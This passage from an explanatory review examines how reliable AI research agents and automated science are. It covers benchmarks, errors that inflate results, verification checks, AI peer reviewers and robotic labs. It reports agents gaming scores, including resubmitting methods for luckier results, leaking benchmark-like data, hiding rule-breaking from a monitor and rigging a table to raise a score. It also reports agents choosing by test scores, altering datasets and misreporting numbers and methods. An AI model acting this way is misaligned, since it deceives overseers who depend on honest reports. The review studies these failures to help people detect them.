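(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

On each benchmark, 0 meant no change from the untrained model and 1 meant perfect behaviour. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

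The strongest evidence comes from tests the agents could not optimize for. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But when agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so the good results depended on people having chosen several different benchmarks beforehand.

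For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and scores vary by chance. If all 150 were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. Chen and colleagues conclude, fairly it seems, that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale people can't match.

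The agents in this project used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the two rejected papers. The software around the model and the standard of success were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that an agent's reliability depends heavily on whether somebody has already turned the research question into a good score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents went wrong in deciding what evidence would answer the question, which they had to do themselves.

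Much research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important AI safety tasks lack one, and that both people and agents may miss systematic errors in them. The research would then look convincing and give false confidence, even if no system had tried to sabotage it. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it. In the shadow evaluations, the experts noticed the bad reasoning, but they had already spent months on the same questions, and few supervisors would know each project that well.

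### Errors that make results look better than they are

Many of the errors in agents' work make the results look better than they are. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because an agent that keeps whatever scores well will tend to keep errors that raise the score. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory for several of these errors in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the source of the impossible 100% accuracies mentioned earlier. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, in which a hidden rule determines whether a string of coloured shapes is accepted.

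A method looks better on an easy test or when compared with a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory each choose four of 20 datasets for its experiments. When the list included the best known score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist's selections came from the easiest of five difficulty groups, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

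Unfair comparisons have a similar effect. In the personas project, the agent's main claim did not hold up once the agent gave a rival method the same amount of training. The agent accepted the result, as a careful researcher would. Without that comparison, its paper would have reported an advantage that did not exist.

Sakana's workshop paper shows how test examples can leak into training unintentionally. Luo and colleagues checked 20 runs each of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory and found no sign that either had used test data in training. The impossible accuracies came instead from changes to the dataset. The AI Scientist had cut it down or replaced it with one of its own in five runs, and Agent Laboratory had done so in two. An invented dataset can be more misleading than a leak, because the reported result no longer concerns the original problem.

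Researchers normally compare versions of a model on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. If they choose the version with the highest test score, that score is partly luck and overstates how well the model will do on new data. Luo and colleagues tested whether AI systems do this by giving each system five experiments to choose from, ranked by their training and validation results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment ranked first had the worst test score and the one ranked last had the best. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist chose the first-ranked experiment 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it, while its rate of choosing the last-ranked one rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices changed in the same direction, but less.

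The same error can occur inside a single analysis. In a study of type 2 diabetes, Kosmos searched several databases for links between 12 proteins and a group of five genes they might regulate. One protein passed the usual significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.042, but a match for the same protein in another database was far from significant, at 0.31. Even with only one independent test per protein, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one passing if none had a real link. Kosmos still included the protein in its explanation of how a genetic variant protects against the disease. The team found outside evidence for the role of one of the genes, but the evidence it describes does not concern the protein.

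Newer agents still exploit randomness in scores. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others had built training data to imitate the benchmark, which is a form of leakage. A few had hidden rule-breaking from the monitor, which goes beyond ordinary research error. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring detected, so the true rate may be higher.

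*Invented and misused references.* Ding and colleagues list invented citations as one reason a finished manuscript may not contain a real discovery. These are the easiest errors to find, because a reader or a program can look up the reference. A real paper cited for the wrong thing is harder to spot. Sakana's workshop paper credited the invention of a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. Kosmos links its literature claims to real sources, yet experts rejected five of the 28 claims they checked.

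Most of the other errors are nearly impossible to detect from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues gave a language model a mixture of sound and faulty projects and asked it to identify the faults. Some of the faults had occurred naturally, and the team had planted others. The model was right 51% of the time when it was given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it was also given the code and logs. The systems in this study date from 2025, and the 2026 shadow evaluations found far less misreporting, so some of these errors may have become rarer. But the studies used different tasks and looked for different faults, so they can't show how much rarer.

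## Tests and records that make computational findings checkable

Code, logs and fresh data can expose many errors that aren't visible in a finished paper, but each kind of check misses some.

### Eight kinds of check

Ding and colleagues rank checks by how far passing guarantees that a claim is true (soundness) and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right (resistance to gaming).

| Rank | Check | Typical use |
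|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Executable test, which runs a program and compares the outcome with a known answer | Coding agents |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories, physics |
| 4 | Tracing a claim to its cited source | Literature reviews |
| 5 | Proxy score, which measures a stand-in for the real goal | Loops that optimize a metric |
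| 6 | Human expert's judgment | Joint work by people and AI |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or system logs | Multi-agent systems |
| 8 | A model's own judgment | Automated review |

Experts rank low because good writing can mislead them but has no effect on a test. The ranking assumes that soundness and resistance to gaming rise together, which isn't always true. A citation check can show that a source exists and supports a sentence, but Ding and colleagues concede that a correctly cited source doesn't make the conclusion true. In the shadow evaluations described earlier, experts rejected a paper that drew a general conclusion from a few failed tests. A citation check or a proxy score would probably have missed that flaw, so an expert is the better check for such claims.

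The ranking of tests and measurements is also open to dispute. A test covers only what its author thought of. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to rearrange a database table so that a language model could process it faster. Its program moved values from one column to another, which raised the score but ruined the table. A physical measurement can also mislead, but a program usually can't change the sample to get a better result.

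A single system can make claims that are checkable to different degrees. When an agent schedules telescope observations, the follow-up observation shows whether the target was worth observing, but nothing checks the agent's interpretation of the spectrum. An equation that predicts new data well has passed an executable test of its predictions, but it may not be the true physical law, because other equations could fit the same data. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-tested claim tends to make an untested one beside it seem more credible, so a supervisor should ask which check each claim has passed.

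### Rerunning the code

Meng and colleagues at Google reran the programs of five research agents, including their own, ScientistOne, and compared the resulting scores with those in the agents' papers. Each agent wrote 15 papers on problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between clouds. The team allowed a difference of 1% between the reported and rerun scores, or more if the scoring program's results varied by chance. It left out three papers per agent because their scores depended on the speed of the hardware.

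Only five of the remaining 12 papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 passed. One of the seven that failed reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79 when it was rerun. The logs showed that the model that wrote the paper had seen results from every stage of the project and had taken 25.39 from a side experiment with a different version of the program. Four of the seven had this kind of error.

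A failed rerun doesn't always mean that the paper misreported its result. Five programs by another agent, AutoResearchClaw, crashed because helper files were missing.

### Withheld data and registered plans

The Transmitter's essay proposes private test data as another safeguard. The agent explores the open data, then commits to a hypothesis, its code and the result that would count as success. Someone else, who has kept the private data from the agent, runs that analysis on it once. A pattern that arose by chance in the open data will usually not appear in the private data.

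Whoever holds the locked test data should score the agent's method only once, because the agent could use further scores to adjust its method to fit that data. The test data must also be separate from the data the agent uses to develop its method. In Sakana's workshop paper, the two overlapped. Even a clean split can't reveal a fault that affects both sets of data, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

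In a preregistration, the researcher sets out a dated plan in advance, stating the hypothesis, the main outcome, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan to see whether the researcher switched to a more favourable outcome, dropped awkward cases or presented a chance discovery as a prediction.

Agents make it easier to register an analysis plan after seeing the results. A person who has spent months on an analysis would have trouble passing it off as a plan, but an agent can try an analysis in minutes and then register the version that worked. The plan's date proves little unless the agent had no access to the data at that time, so registering the plan and locking the data away work best together.

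### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

If an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and no effect exists in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 results must then meet a threshold of 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. The stricter threshold also makes the agent miss more real effects.

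A milder method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With four tests at the 5% level, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

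In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether AI reviewers catch severe errors more often than subtle ones. For four types of error in astrophysics papers, the p-values were 0.005, 0.026, 0.126 and 0.397. Only the first met its threshold. The second missed its threshold of 0.025 by 0.001, though it would have counted as significant in a study with one test. In machine-learning papers, the p-values were 0.006, 0.029, 0.030 and 0.143. Because the third met its threshold of 0.0375, the first three all counted as significant, even though the second was above its own threshold.

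Neither correction works unless the reader knows how many tests were run. A log of every attempt supplies that number for one agent, but not for a whole field. If 1,000 agents each test one false hypothesis, about 50 will find a significant result, and each of those 50 will have an accurate log showing only one test. Researchers would need a shared register of attempts for the mass searches of open datasets predicted in The Transmitter's essay.

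### Falsification with a bounded error rate

It is often unclear in advance how many tests an agent will run. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that keeps testing a hypothesis until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out. It limits the chance of a false positive no matter how many tests it runs.

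One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. A design agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true. It has access to the available datasets' column names and descriptions but none of the data, so it can't choose a test based on the result it would give. A second model discards proposals that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis. An execution agent then writes the code, analyses the data and reports a p-value.

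POPPER converts each p-value into an "e-value", a measure of evidence that researchers can multiply across tests. The formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. The published example is consistent with κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p.

| Test for ZAP70 | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
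| Its activity across tissues matches that of genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change its activity also affect the pathway | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants in it are linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value and, judging by the published total, counted as another 0.5. POPPER accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false positive rate the user will tolerate. The team set α at 10%, so the product had to reach 10, which it did after the fourth test.

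The limit holds because an e-value averages at most 1 when there is no effect, like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of reaching ten dollars, no matter when he stops.

Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positive rate on datasets whose columns they had shuffled to remove any real relationship. The rates on three benchmarks were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, compared with 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3% for a standard method of pooling p-values that doesn't correct for stopping when the result looks good. POPPER also confirmed about 60% of the true hypotheses. On one benchmark, nine computational biologists had success and error rates similar to POPPER's, though the sample was small. POPPER was 9.7 times faster.

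The mathematical guarantee depends on the agents doing their part correctly. In particular, POPPER must test only for effects that would be absent if the hypothesis were false. When the team removed the model that screens out irrelevant tests, false positives rose to 34% on one benchmark. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 78%. Misreading a p-value was the most common cause of the failures the team analysed.

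Shuffled data may also be too easy a test. Two genes can be active in the same tissues merely because immune cells use both, without one regulating the other. Shuffling removes such correlations, but real data contain many of them, so POPPER's false positive rate could be higher in practice than these figures.

### What AI reviewers catch

Many claims have no test of this kind, and laboratories increasingly use other models to review them. Zubeldia and colleagues tested such reviews by planting 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Twelve AI reviewers read both the altered and unaltered versions of each paper. The table shows, for six of the reviewers, the share of planted errors each caught and the share of its comments on unaltered papers that were clearly wrong.

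| Reviewer | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning | Wrong comments, astrophysics | Wrong comments, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
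| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Skepthical, the team's system, combines several models with computer algebra, executable code and a step that downloads and reads cited papers. The download step helped most in astrophysics, where Skepthical caught 46.7% of citation errors and none of the other eleven systems caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did, so supervisors should require any check they want done.

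Even the best of these reviewers misses many errors. Catching one error in a paper hardly changed the chance of catching another, so a reviewer that finds 70.6% of errors will miss at least one in about 65% of papers that contain three. False alarms were most common in mathematics. The leading systems were wrong in 30% of their mathematical comments on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers. This is a reason for caution about *To Err Is Human* (2025), in which an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper, more than half of them in mathematics. That checker was a different system, and its false alarm rate may differ.

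In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI review system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported every measure, and no system flagged that either was missing. These statements are a reader's main protection against selective reporting. The best system also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, which someone would have to sort through, and Litvak didn't measure how many were right.

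Tests with planted errors don't measure other parts of a reviewer's job, such as judging whether a study answers its question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. One AI reviewer noticed a physiologically impossible heart rate. Another criticized a method for being no more accurate than other methods, though its purpose may have been to come close to their accuracy with less computation.

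### When author and reviewer share mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Any forecasters would show some correlation, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer and that more accurate models do so more often, so better models may not be more independent.

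Reviewers of papers seem to overlap less in the errors they catch. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between reviewers, and Skepthical and Claude Code caught citation and numerical errors almost independently. Combining reviewers is therefore worthwhile, as Litvak's rise from 71 to 93 also shows. But all 11 systems on his leaderboard missed the same seven errors in 100, because some errors are hard for every model. If the systems had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed only about one in 6,500.

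A supervisor should worry most that the reviewer will share the misjudgments of the agent that wrote the paper. A model that has learned to regard a weak baseline as standard will use it in its own papers and accept it when reviewing others. Tests with the planted errors can't reveal this, because those errors were made by altering existing papers, not by an agent doing its own research. Reviewers could catch a smaller share of the errors that agents make themselves.

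The problem gets worse if the agent revises its paper to satisfy the reviewer, because each round leaves in the errors that the reviewer can't detect. *Review Arcade* (2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that automated rewriting tends to raise AI reviewers' scores without a matching gain in quality. A sensible precaution is to let the agent revise with one reviewer while the supervisor keeps a different one, like withheld data, for a single audit at the end.

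### What developers release today

All these safeguards depend on what outsiders can inspect. Of the 24 research systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with random seeds or execution traces. Developers released the prompts for 71% of the systems and disclosed how they had selected the reported results for 67%. For the other third, readers can't correct for the number of attempts behind the results.

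With only 24 systems, the true share with seeds or traces could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 59%, even if the systems were a random selection. Ding and colleagues' warning about their labels also applies here. The two coders agreed about released materials for nine of the ten sampled systems, but about the disclosure of selection for only six, so the gap between code and traces is more reliable than the figure for selection.

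AI auditors should also release the data and code that readers need to check their work. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous audit of published economics in which two AI agents redid the analyses and a third checked them. The audit reported problems, which one of the economists disputes. Its author released no data or code, so readers had no way to check the audit.

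### Tying each claim to its evidence

Before writing a paper, ScientistOne drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a line in a log, a score file, a reference or the result of a side experiment. A program checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the experiment. A model then checks for exaggerations and unfair comparisons, and the system removes or rewrites the claims that fail. After turning the outline into a paper, the system checks each claim again, because rewording can introduce errors. The final version omits the tags, so a reader needs the underlying records to check the claims.

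Meng and colleagues compared the five agents on whether their reported scores could be reproduced, whether their programs broke the rules of the task, whether their references existed, and whether the methods described in their papers matched their code.

| System | Scores reproduced | Programs that broke rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
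| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

These results are impressive, but the team tested its own system on the kinds of error it was designed to prevent. Sakana's agent was also a poor fit for the tasks, and the team advises against comparing its figures for broken rules and for matching the code. Language models judged both by majority vote. Only two of five objected to a DeepScientist program that used the same trick of moving values between columns, so the program was cleared.

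ScientistOne failed these checks once, with a paper that claimed a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The code was an ordinary routing procedure that never called a language model. In a separate check, 627 of the 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers matched the log, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. But that check allowed a difference of 5%, so a result of 80 could appear as 83 and still pass.

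Other designs focus more on failures and the limits of a claim. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) proposes a record modelled on Git, the software programmers use to track changes. The record keeps failed experiments and abandoned branches, and Luo stresses that a finding can pass its integrity checks and still be false. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system that narrows its conclusions when the evidence is weak. For example, the system may report only that a method works as a whole, without crediting any one part.

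Long records are also hard to use. Ding and colleagues cite research in which leading models, given the log of a failed multi-agent project, identified the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time.

A finding with a complete record can still come from a poor experiment. An automated reviewer accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, more than any other agent's, but gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness. The reviewer ran on the same model that had written the papers, so even these scores may be generous. Its most frequent complaints across all five agents were missing comparisons with published methods and a lack of tests in a complete working system. ScientistOne's rejected papers also contained vague claims such as "near-optimal", which its checks of numbers and sources often missed.

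## Laboratory science and what an experiment settles

To find out whether a drug changes living cells, a person or a robot must put the drug on the cells and measure what happens. Logs and test programs cannot show this. The experiment is an independent check because whatever led a language model to a false hypothesis does not affect how the cells behave.

An experiment also tests only a narrow claim. Biologists often rely on assays, which are standard procedures for measuring one property of a sample, such as how fast cells grow. A positive assay shows that a drug changed that property in those cells, at that dose and over those hours. The claim that attracts attention is usually broader, such as that the drug could treat a disease or that it acts through a particular gene. Measurements also vary from dish to dish, so even the narrow claim needs repeated tests. In May 2026, *Nature* published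 papers on two AI systems, Robin and Co-Scientist, whose drug proposals had passed assays like these.

### Robin's candidate for a blinding disease

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin to propose treatments, analyse experimental results and then propose further treatments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues used it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and describe the work in *Robin* (2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper.

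The team gave Robin only the name of the disease. Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top proposal concerned the retina's support cells, which take up debris and break it down. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells take up more debris. It then drew on about 400 more papers to propose 30 existing drugs, which the language model ranked the same way.

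People took over at that point. They picked drugs from the top of the list, looked up doses in the literature, grew the cells and ran the tests. They also changed the assay. Robin had suggested feeding the retinal cells pieces of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells whose debris retinal cells of this type clear in the eye. The team used bacterial particles instead because these were available. The particles glow once they reach the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has taken up. The assay therefore measured how much bacterial material a standard line of retinal cells took up in three hours. A drug that increases this uptake may well help the cells clear photoreceptor debris too, but showing that would take another experiment.

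In the first round, a compound called Y-27632 raised uptake. It blocks the ROCK enzymes, which help control a cell's internal skeleton. A paper in Robin's search had already reported this effect in human retinal cells, so the result mainly showed that the assay could detect a known effect. Robin used the result to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma.

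Robin calculated that ripasudil raised uptake 7.5-fold compared with the solvent alone, but a human scientist who analysed the same data calculated a 1.75-fold increase. The data came from a flow cytometer, which measures the light from one cell at a time. An analyst then draws boundaries, called gates, to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and averages the brightness of the rest. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar, except that the human also subtracted background light. The background was minimal, so subtracting it doesn't obviously explain the fourfold difference between the results.

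Both analyses agree that the drug increased uptake. A supervisor who asked only whether a human had confirmed the finding would have been told yes. But if she needed the size of the effect to decide whether the drug was worth a trial, she would have two incompatible answers. Robin can run ten analyses of the same data and combine them, which evens out choices that vary from run to run but would not correct a choice that all ten make.

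The claim that ripasudil beat Y-27632 is weaker still. The team used the highest dose it found for each drug, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 for Y-27632, so the fivefold higher concentration could explain ripasudil's advantage. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

Robin also proposed an experiment on how Y-27632 works. The team sequenced RNA from treated and untreated cells to measure how active each gene was. Robin's analysis found that ABCA1, a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells, was three times as active in the treated cells. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, reports that later work also found an increase with ripasudil, and rightly calls the gene a clue to how the treatment works, not proof. Since both drugs block ROCK, these results can't show whether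 the gene responds to the loss of ROCK activity or to any increase in uptake. Comparing both drugs with one that raises uptake in another way could help separate the two explanations.

Even the number of drugs tested is unclear. The preprint describes five treatments in the first round, while FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten. The preprint lists 20 treatments in all, counting a pair used together as one, which fits ten in each round. FutureHouse later highlighted a third drug from that list, KL001, which may act through the cells' daily clock. If these three were the only successes, the success rate would be 15% if 20 treatments were tested, or 20% if 15 were. A supervisor would need to know exactly how many treatments were tested to judge the system's next list of candidates.

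Rodriques and colleagues call the intellectual side of the project "entirely AI-driven", which is largely true of the hypotheses but understates what people did. People changed the assay, set the doses, turned Robin's outlines into working protocols and prepared the raw sequencing data. Robin's analysis agent depended heavily on instructions written by experts. Because Robin nearly always used its tools in the same order, the team replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps. People were close enough to the work throughout to notice if something went wrong, so the project is weak evidence about how Robin would do if people only audited it occasionally.

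According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the developers said that ripasudil needs further validation and that the discovery was not a bold leap of the kind AI has made in games. They have since tested the approach in retinal stem cells taken from people, which addresses the worry that the effect is limited to one cell line. No trial has yet shown that the drug helps patients with the disease.

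### Co-Scientist and the missing comparison

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses but leaves the experiments and most of the decisions to researchers, who set the goal and choose which proposals to test. It consists of several agents based on the Gemini model. Some generate ideas, others criticize, compare or refine them, and a supervising agent coordinates the work. The agents can search the web and consult databases of drugs and proteins. Nature Asia notes that Google designed the system for all of science, though the first tests focused on biomedicine.

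In one test, the researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose five drugs from a list of 30 candidates for laboratory testing, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells at concentrations that doctors could plausibly reach in patients. Both the system and the experts therefore contributed to the success rate. Testing some of the 25 rejected candidates would have shown how much the experts' selection contributed.

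Three successes out of five is also a very imprecise result, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. More important, the result means little unless we know how often drugs chosen without AI would succeed. Many drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish. If 40% of the drugs a competent chemist might propose without AI would pass this assay, the chance that at least three out of five such drugs would pass is about 32%.

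The obvious comparison is with computational methods that drug researchers already use. One looks for drugs whose effect on gene activity is the opposite of the disease's. Another simulates how well a molecule fits into a target protein. A fair test would take the top ten drugs from one of these methods, the top ten from Co-Scientist and ten drawn at random from the same library, and test them all in the same assay without telling the laboratory which were which. Neither the leukaemia experiments nor Robin's included such a comparison. They compared treated cells with untreated ones, which shows whether a drug has an effect but not whether the AI system was a good way to find it.

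Robin's team compared the language model's ranking of hypotheses with experts' rankings. On average, about seven of the model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, and the model was more consistent than the experts when judging the same pair twice. But the team had used the experts' judgments to write the model's instructions, so the agreement mainly shows that the model reproduced their preferences. Only the assay could test whether drugs that experts prefer are more likely to work.

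Co-Scientist also proposed less obvious drugs. Clinical Laboratory International reports that, without further human input, the system nominated KIRA6, a compound that blocks part of a cell's response to stress. The researchers tested selected candidates on four lines of leukaemia cells and on one line of non-cancerous cells, which can show whether a compound kills healthy cells too. KIRA6 was most active against one leukaemia line and less active against two others. It could work better against some forms of the disease than others, but the researchers tested too few cell lines to tell which.

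The closest thing to a comparison is a separate study of liver fibrosis (scarring). Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist for three drugs and chose two himself because they featured prominently in the fibrosis literature. According to Google DeepMind (2026), his laboratory tested all five on live human liver cells, and his two had no effect. Thakur reports that two of Co-Scientist's three worked, in a study that assessed 25 drugs in total.

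This is encouraging, but only five drugs were tested. If two of the five work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance. Peltz's two picks also represent only one expert using one simple rule. The liver cells grew in organoids, small three-dimensional cultures that reproduce some features of an organ. They are closer to a liver than a flat layer of cells is, but they lack a body's blood supply and an immune system that reacts as a patient's would.

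Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both *Nature* papers deal mostly with simple hypotheses that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. An assay can test such a hypothesis and give a clear yes or no. Testing a theory of why a disease develops would usually take many experiments, and someone would have to decide what the results show when they conflict.

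### From Adam to the yeast laboratory at Chalmers

Researchers ran the experiments for Robin and Co-Scientist, but a much older line of work uses robots to run them. Adam was a robot scientist that studied yeast genes, and Ross King's team announced its main findings in 2009 after checking them by hand. King and his colleagues then built Eve to screen drugs, including possible treatments for neglected tropical diseases. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), an announcement by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes Eve, which is now housed there and has been updated with language models and automated reasoning.

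*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop from the Chalmers group that again works on yeast. The system derives its hypotheses from logical rules instead of having its language model invent them. The group assembled about 60,000 known relationships between yeast genes, chemicals and traits, and a program searched them for rules, an approach called inductive logic programming. The program found 735 sets of rules, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. Combined with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells, these gave 1,933 predictions about how 16 amino acids affect yeast under chemical stress. Anyone can read the rule behind a prediction, whereas the basis for a language model's guess is harder to see.

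*Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian account of the study, describes the next steps. An agent based on GPT-4o drafted experimental plans, a second chose the best and a third turned it into instructions for the equipment. Robots mixed the chemicals, grew the yeast for about 20 hours and measured its growth. They grew ten separate cultures for each condition, so that one odd culture would not determine the result. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, then measured the cells' contents.

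Most of the predictions concerned interactions, in which two substances together have an effect that their separate effects don't explain. In an invented example, an amino acid alone leaves yeast growth at 95% of normal and a toxic chemical alone leaves it at 45%. If the two act independently, yeast given both should grow at about 43% of normal (95% of 45%). Growth of 30% would suggest that the amino acid makes the chemical more harmful. Experiments supported the system's prediction of this kind of interaction between arginine and caffeine. Arginine alone slowed the yeast slightly, caffeine alone cut growth by more than half, and the combination had a stronger effect than either.

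Other predictions failed. Lysine should have made the yeast more sensitive to high concentrations of sugar, but it clearly protected the cells. Some results with formic acid looked positive, but a control substance had at least as strong an effect as the amino acid being tested. The effect was therefore not specific to the amino acid, and the group did not count these results as confirmation. Without the control, the loop could have recorded them as successes and based its next hypotheses on them.

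Even the confirmed predictions do not establish the mechanism. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine, as predicted, but the group suspects the direct cause may be a substance the cells make from glutamate. The growth measurements support the prediction equally well in either case.

The university's announcement describes discoveries made with "minimal human intervention", but people still prepared the starting solutions, carried some of the plates between unconnected machines, and checked the plans for safety. Accounts differ on who chose the hypotheses. The Brighter Side of News reports that researchers selected those involving five amino acids, while according to the Russian account, the system could choose without human help. Perhaps people narrowed the field and the system chose within it. Either way, carrying plates and checking plans is much less work than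 Robin's team did, so this is better evidence that people could supervise a laboratory without performing the work, though only for simple hypotheses in one species of yeast.

Antena 3's *Cercetătorii suedezi au creat un „om de știință artificial” care își concepe* reports that King told journalists people will remain essential in such laboratories for setting priorities, interpreting the wider context, developing research programmes and upholding ethical rules. These are a supervisor's tasks, except for interpretation, because someone who interprets every result has to go through each one.

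Antena 3 also reports that the Chalmers system itself analysed the data, decided whether each prediction had held up and revised those that had not. The yeast experiments provided evidence independent of the system's predictions, but the system's own software interpreted that evidence.

### When software misreads the experiment

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California shows how much depends on that reading. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and identify the product. In late 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

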